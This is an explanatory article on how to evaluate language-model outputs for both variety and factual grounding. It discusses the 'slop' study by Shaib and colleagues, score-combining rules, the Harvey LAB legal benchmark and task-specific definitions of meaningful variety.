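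Consistency can be useful even when several answers are reasonable. *Beyond One Output* (2026) reports interviews with people who write prompts, who wanted consistent output for some tasks, such as facts, and varied output for others, such as creative writing. Zhang and colleagues say that health and legal advice needs to be reliable. When asked which car to buy in 2023, GPT-4o named the same Toyota in all five of the answers they show, while eight people named eight different cars. One of those was a 2025 model, so human variety includes mistakes.

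The car example also shows why ratings of single answers don't capture the benefit of variety. Each person who asks may be happy with the Toyota, and none of them sees what the others were told. If the alternatives are slightly worse on average, varying the answer means each user can expect a slightly worse recommendation, but the public hears more than one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how close the alternatives are in quality and how much harm it does if everyone gets the same advice.

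### Can users simply ask for variety?

The best argument for leaving variety to prompts is that the user knows when it is needed. Someone who wants ten ideas can ask for them without adding randomness for users who want a dependable answer. Prompts can also work very well. Zhang and colleagues asked three models for another answer while keeping the previous ones in the conversation. Over eight answers, all three roughly matched the variety of eight human writers, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro scored higher than the writers on utility. Verbalized sampling, which asks for several answers with their probabilities, also recovers variety without retraining.

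The method is less effective for long texts. In the study by Chung and colleagues, GPT-4o's stories remained far less varied than human ones even when it was prompted to write something very different from its earlier stories. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) tested prompts that had models brainstorm first or write several stories in one conversation. With every prompt, instruction-tuned models' stories varied much less in meaning than base models' stories.

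Asking again also helps only the person who asks. If a thousand people each request one birthday poem, none has a reason to ask for a second, and the model has no access to what it wrote for the others. A general instruction to be original is a poor substitute. When Zhang and colleagues told models to give each user a novel answer, variety barely increased.

A provider could make a model's answers more varied without retraining it, for example by generating a list of answers to each request and showing the user one at random. But if an evaluation scores one answer at a time, the provider would lose points whenever the random answer was worse than the model's most common one. Scoring sets of answers would give the provider a reason to add variety, through training or hidden prompts, and it could still offer a setting for users who want the most predictable answer.

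## Can one evaluation reward both varied style and sound content?

One evaluation can reward both varied style and sound content if it checks the content of each answer before counting any variety, and specifies what may vary in each kind of request. Adding or multiplying separate scores for variety and content lets variety make up for invented claims. Hardly any experiments have measured both on the same answers, so it is still unclear whether models must give up some of one to gain the other.

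### What do experts mean by "slop"?

People use "slop" for low-quality text that seems to come from AI, whether the fault is dull writing or false claims. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, tried to make the word measurable. They asked 19 people in fields such as writing, linguistics, philosophy and language technology to define it, and sorted the definitions into three themes:

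- Information utility covers density (how much substance the text has for its length) and relevance.
- Information quality covers factuality and bias, which includes a missing point of view where the reader expects one.
- Style quality covers structure (repetition and formulaic patterns), coherence and tone.

Three professional copy-editors then read news articles and short answers to search queries, some written by people. They first decided whether each text was slop overall, then highlighted the faulty passages and sorted them into these categories. All three read the same 45 articles and 10 answers so the researchers could compare their judgements.

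The main measure of agreement was Gwet's AC1, which allows for agreement by chance:

$$AC_1 = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = 2q(1-q)$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of texts on which two editors agree, and $q$ is the average share of texts they mark. Suppose each editor marks 10 of 100 texts, five of them in common. They agree on 90 texts, so $p_o$ is 0.90, $p_e$ is 0.18 and AC1 is 0.88. Kappa, a more common measure, would be only 0.44, because it estimates chance agreement differently and tends to be low when one label is rare.

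For each of the three pairs of editors, agreement on whether a text was slop overall was close to chance (AC1 of 0.07, 0.16 and 0.21). The table shows the automatic measures that the paper proposes and the editors' agreement on each category.

| Category | AC1 | Kappa | Automatic measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 0.55 | 0.17 | predictability of the words, ideas per word |
| Relevance | 0.24 | 0.17 | none reliable |
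| Factuality | 0.75 | 0.18 | none reliable |
| Bias | 0.73 | 0.15 | share of subjective words |
| Structure | 0.15 | 0.13 | repeated phrases and sentence templates |
| Coherence | 0.51 | 0.11 | none reliable |
| Tone | 0.24 | 0.01 | partial: length and reading difficulty |

The editors agreed well about facts and hardly at all about structure as measured by AC1, but kappa was almost the same for both. The 0.75 for factuality also looks too high, since the figures for the three pairs of editors were 0.83, 0.30 and 0.17, which average 0.43. On news articles alone, AC1 for structure was 0.51. The study is therefore weak evidence that facts are much easier to agree on than style, but it does show that experienced editors often disagree about both, even after three rounds of discussion.

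### What predicted the label, and could software detect it?

In news articles, the editors' overall label was associated with problems of relevance, density, tone, coherence and bias, but factual problems were not a significant predictor. In answers to search queries, factual and structural problems were the strongest predictors of the label. These answers averaged only about 55 words, which leaves little room for padding.

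A model that learned to avoid the overall label could therefore write better news articles that still contain invented quotations, so an evaluator who cares about facts has to score factual accuracy separately.

Automatic methods were poor at predicting the editors' overall slop label. Given one text that an editor had called slop and one that an editor had not, the best program, which used only features of sentence structure, ranked the slop higher 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Shaib and colleagues also gave the editors' guide to three AI judges (GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini). The judges called 3–8% of the texts slop, compared with about 34% for the editors, and agreed with the editors only at chance level. However, the editors barely agreed with one another, so no judge could have agreed with them closely.

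When GPT-5 looked for one category at a time, its results seemed better, but it was no better than random choice at picking out news articles with faults. It found faults in 80% of the articles. The editors had found faults in 81% of the articles it flagged and in 82% of all the articles.

These results suggest using a different method for each criterion. A program can count repeated phrases and templates. A claim-by-claim check can test facts when a source is available. Relevance, coherence and tone still need human readers, or an AI judge whose ratings have already matched those of human readers on similar texts. Variety across texts needs its own measure, because the seven categories describe one text at a time.

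### Four ways to combine the scores

Suppose an evaluator gives each of three models two scores from 0 to 1, one for grounding (the share of its claims that a source supports) and one for variety across its answers.

| Model | Grounding | Variety | Average | Product | Variety, if grounding is at least 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.575 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.80 | **0.75** | **0.56** | excluded |
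| C | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.45 | **0.50** |

B ranks first by both the average and the product, although 30% of its claims are unsupported. Requiring a grounding score of at least 0.85 excludes B, and C then ranks first.

The average gives the scores equal weight, but other weights can change the winner. B wins if grounding counts for less than 60% of the total, C wins between 60% and about 86%, and A wins above that. The evaluator therefore needs a reason for choosing particular weights.

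Multiplying the two scores means that a very low score on either one pulls the total down sharply, and a zero on either makes the total zero. Researchers already use products for related purposes. DARLING multiplies quality by distinctness, and CS4, a story-writing benchmark, multiplies a story's coherence by the share of instructions it follows. But with a product, a high score can still make up for a mediocre one. The ranking also depends on where each scale starts. If the same variety scores were rescaled to run from 0.5 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1, B would have 0.90 and C 0.75. The products would then be 0.63 for B and 0.675 for C, so C would win although no model had changed.

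With a minimum grounding score of 0.85, no amount of variety can make up for a lower score. The drawback is that a model at 0.84 gets nothing, while a model at 0.86 gets full credit for its variety. Developers also have no reason to improve grounding beyond the minimum, and could even let it fall to just above 0.85 in exchange for more variety.

The passing score also has to account for the checker's errors. With the error rates of the FACTS Grounding judges, a model whose answers were all grounded would score about 78%, so no model could be expected to reach 85%. A model with 85% of its answers grounded would score about 73%, so the passing score would have to be about 73% to require that level of grounding.

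If an evaluation applies the minimum grounding score only to a model's average, the model can get credit for variety that it invented. Suppose a model gives ten equally long answers. Nine repeat one grounded idea, and the tenth is different and entirely invented. Average grounding is 0.90, which passes, but all the variety comes from the invented answer. If the evaluation instead applies the minimum to each answer and then counts the different answers that remain, the model gets credit for one idea.

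The last option is to publish the scores separately. None of the three models beats another on both measures, so each could suit some readers, and separate scores let readers choose. But training and rankings usually need a single number. An evaluator can use a bar for the ranking and publish both scores beside it.

### A bar in use: legal documents

Harvey, a company that makes AI software for lawyers, created the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), in which a model works from a closed set of documents about a client's case. Expert rubrics list what the finished work must contain. LawSites' *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB, an Open-Source Long-Horizon Benchmark* (2026) describes a task about a fictional $458 million acquisition. The model must find nine legal issues planted in the documents, and the rubric has 57 criteria. A task counts as complete only if the work meets every criterion.

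Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* adds a requirement that work be grounded in the source documents. Three AI judges grade the work on each of its 120 private tasks, and a separate check compares the work with those documents. If the check finds a material hallucination, one that would mislead a reader on a substantive point, the task scores zero even if the work meets every criterion. Minor errors don't affect the score.

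The table shows five of the 15 highest-ranked entries, all at the "max" setting.

| Model | Score | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 13.1% | 95.5% | 0.62 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.6% | 90.6% | 0.03 |

Muse Spark 1.3 came tenth of the 15 models. Ranking them only by the share of criteria met would have put it first, even though it averaged more than one seriously misleading claim per task. GPT-6 Astra shows that a low hallucination rate isn't enough either.

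Most of the scores are low because two strict rules apply at once. A model with an independent 96% chance of meeting each of 57 criteria would complete the task only 10% of the time. Artificial Analysis therefore also publishes how often models miss at most one or two criteria, which shows differences between models that don't appear in the main score.

LAB-AA gives no credit for variety, and a law firm probably doesn't want varied conclusions. Artificial Analysis covers style in a separate benchmark, AA-PersonalityBench, which measures how models communicate but not whether they are correct.

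### Does more variety mean less accuracy?

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raising the temperature makes a model choose less probable words, which leads to more creative answers but also more false ones. However, temperature affects every word, including names and dates. Asking for a different plot or tone in the prompt can also add variety, and it can leave those details unchanged.

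Many studies that report a trade-off between diversity and quality don't measure factual accuracy. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025), the base version of Llama-3-8B was 3.15 times as diverse as the tuned version, while the tuned version's quality score was 5.95 times as high as the base version's. But a reward model assigned the quality scores without checking claims against a source.

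Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, approached the question from the other side. They took three methods that earlier work had developed to reduce hallucination and measured their effect on creativity:

- Chain of Verification has a model draft an answer, write questions that test the draft, answer them and revise. It usually increased variety, by about 2–8% in stories and up to 12.5% in programs.
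- DoLa compares the predictions of a model's later layers with those of an earlier layer, and favours words that gain support in the later ones. It reduced variety by about 2–8% in stories and usually by less than 3% in programs.
- Retrieval of relevant documents had no consistent effect on programs. The researchers didn't test it on stories.

So reducing hallucination doesn't always reduce variety. The evidence is indirect, though, because Banerjee and colleagues didn't measure whether the methods made these answers more accurate. Their measures of variety are also limited. For stories, they counted different word sequences, and for programs, they counted techniques that human programmers hadn't used, even if the program failed its tests.

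The evidence on asking a model for several answers with their probabilities is also indirect. *Verbalized Sampling* reports more variety with no loss of factual accuracy, but it tested variety on poems, stories and jokes, and accuracy on short factual questions.

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct test. It measured variety and quality on the same prompts, with five answers to each. AI judges scored quality from 1 to 5, using a checklist written for each prompt. The table compares ordinary repeated requests to Claude 4 Sonnet with a single request that asked for five answers and specified how they should differ. For questions with one right answer, the prompt said that only one answer was correct.

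| Kind of request | Different answers out of 5 | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| One right answer | 1.28 → 1.08 | 3.09 → 3.26 |
| Encyclopedia question | 1.13 → 2.61 | 4.45 → 3.79 |
| Advice or opinion | 1.25 → 4.32 | 4.85 → 4.24 |
| Creative writing | 1.47 → 4.20 | 4.73 → 4.60 |

Creative writing became much more varied with little loss of quality, while answers to encyclopedia questions gained less variety and lost five times as much quality. GPT-4o's quality scores also fell more on encyclopedia questions (from 4.41 to 3.39) than on creative writing (from 4.78 to 4.45).

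Some of the loss in quality seems to come from asking for five answers in one reply, because each answer may be shorter and leave out points on the checklist. When the researchers asked Claude for new answers one at a time, it gave 3.13 different answers per encyclopedia question, and quality fell only to 4.16.

Jain and colleagues conclude that the trade-off may largely disappear when both measures suit the task. Their averages support this better than their results for encyclopedia questions do. Their checklist scores also measure more than grounding. The checklist for a question about Isaac Newton covers accuracy, clarity, relevance and whether the answer mentions a major contribution, so a lower score could reflect a problem with any of these.

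There is therefore very little direct evidence on grounding and variety. A proper test would have several models summarise the same documents many times, under different prompts and training methods. Researchers would check every claim against its source document and measure how much the summaries differed in wording and in content.

### Which differences should count?

The right kind of variety depends on the request. Jain and colleagues define eight kinds of task and state what makes two answers meaningfully different in each. Answers to a mathematics problem can differ in method but should reach the same result, while stories can differ in elements such as plot, genre or point of view. Variety is not useful when a question has one right answer.

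To test these definitions, they asked people who hadn't seen them to judge whether pairs of GPT-4o's answers differed in a way that mattered. AI judges given the definitions correlated with the majority view at 0.90 to 0.94, compared with 0.78 for embedding distance and 0.63 for differences in vocabulary. The test had only 105 pairs, and the AI judges did less well on creative writing (0.67 to 0.87), where people also agreed less.

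A general request for variety can do harm when a question has only one right answer. When asked repeatedly for "a different answer" to such questions, GPT-4o gave an average of 2.19 different answers in five attempts, so at least one was usually wrong. Ordinary repeated sampling produced almost as many, 2.11. When told in the prompt that there was one correct answer, the model averaged 1.06, though it could still repeat the same wrong answer.

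The same problem affects training. In preliminary experiments, Jain and colleagues changed DARLING's reward so that, for questions with one right answer, it multiplies quality by one minus distinctness. In the example about Australia's capital, three of the four answers are Canberra, with a quality score of 1, and one is Sydney, with a score of 0.8. Each Canberra answer now earns 0.67 and Sydney earns 0. But if three answers were Sydney and one was Canberra, each Sydney answer would earn 0.53 and Canberra would earn 0. The rule rewards the majority answer, whether or not it is right. If an answer key exists, using the key alone is safer.

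Three common requests need three different rules:

| Request | What must stay fixed | What may vary | Scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of a document | the main facts | wording, order and sentence structure | bar for grounding and coverage, then stylistic diversity |
| Medical answer | facts, warnings and advice | reading level and tone | strict bar for errors and omissions, no reward for varied content |
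| Story | the user's instructions | plot, characters and style | bar for following the request and for quality, then number of different ideas |

Differences in content between summaries of the same text often suggest a problem. The note about the village museum supports both "The museum opened in 1931 in a former ice store" and "Once an ice store, the building has housed the museum since 1931." These sentences make the same two claims with different structures, so a measure of style should reward the pair. A measure based on embeddings might score the invented sentence about a schoolhouse higher because its content differs more. Summaries can also differ by leaving out different facts, so the bar has to include coverage.

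The wording of a medical answer can vary to suit the reader, but every version must warn of any dangerous drug interaction. When several treatments are reasonable, one answer should describe them all. If the model described a different treatment to each patient, it would score highly on a measure of variety across answers, but every patient would miss the alternatives. Varying the wording is also risky, because changing "may" to "will" can change the meaning. The evaluator should check each version separately and has little reason to reward variety between them.

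A story usually has no source, so a grounding check would fail nearly all of its invented events. The evaluator can instead check the story against the user's instructions. The set of stories about a frightened new king included one about a couple sheltering from a storm, which added variety but had little to do with the prompt. An evaluator that required stories to follow the request would exclude it before counting the plots. If the story is about a real person or event, the evaluator also has to decide which facts the writer may change.
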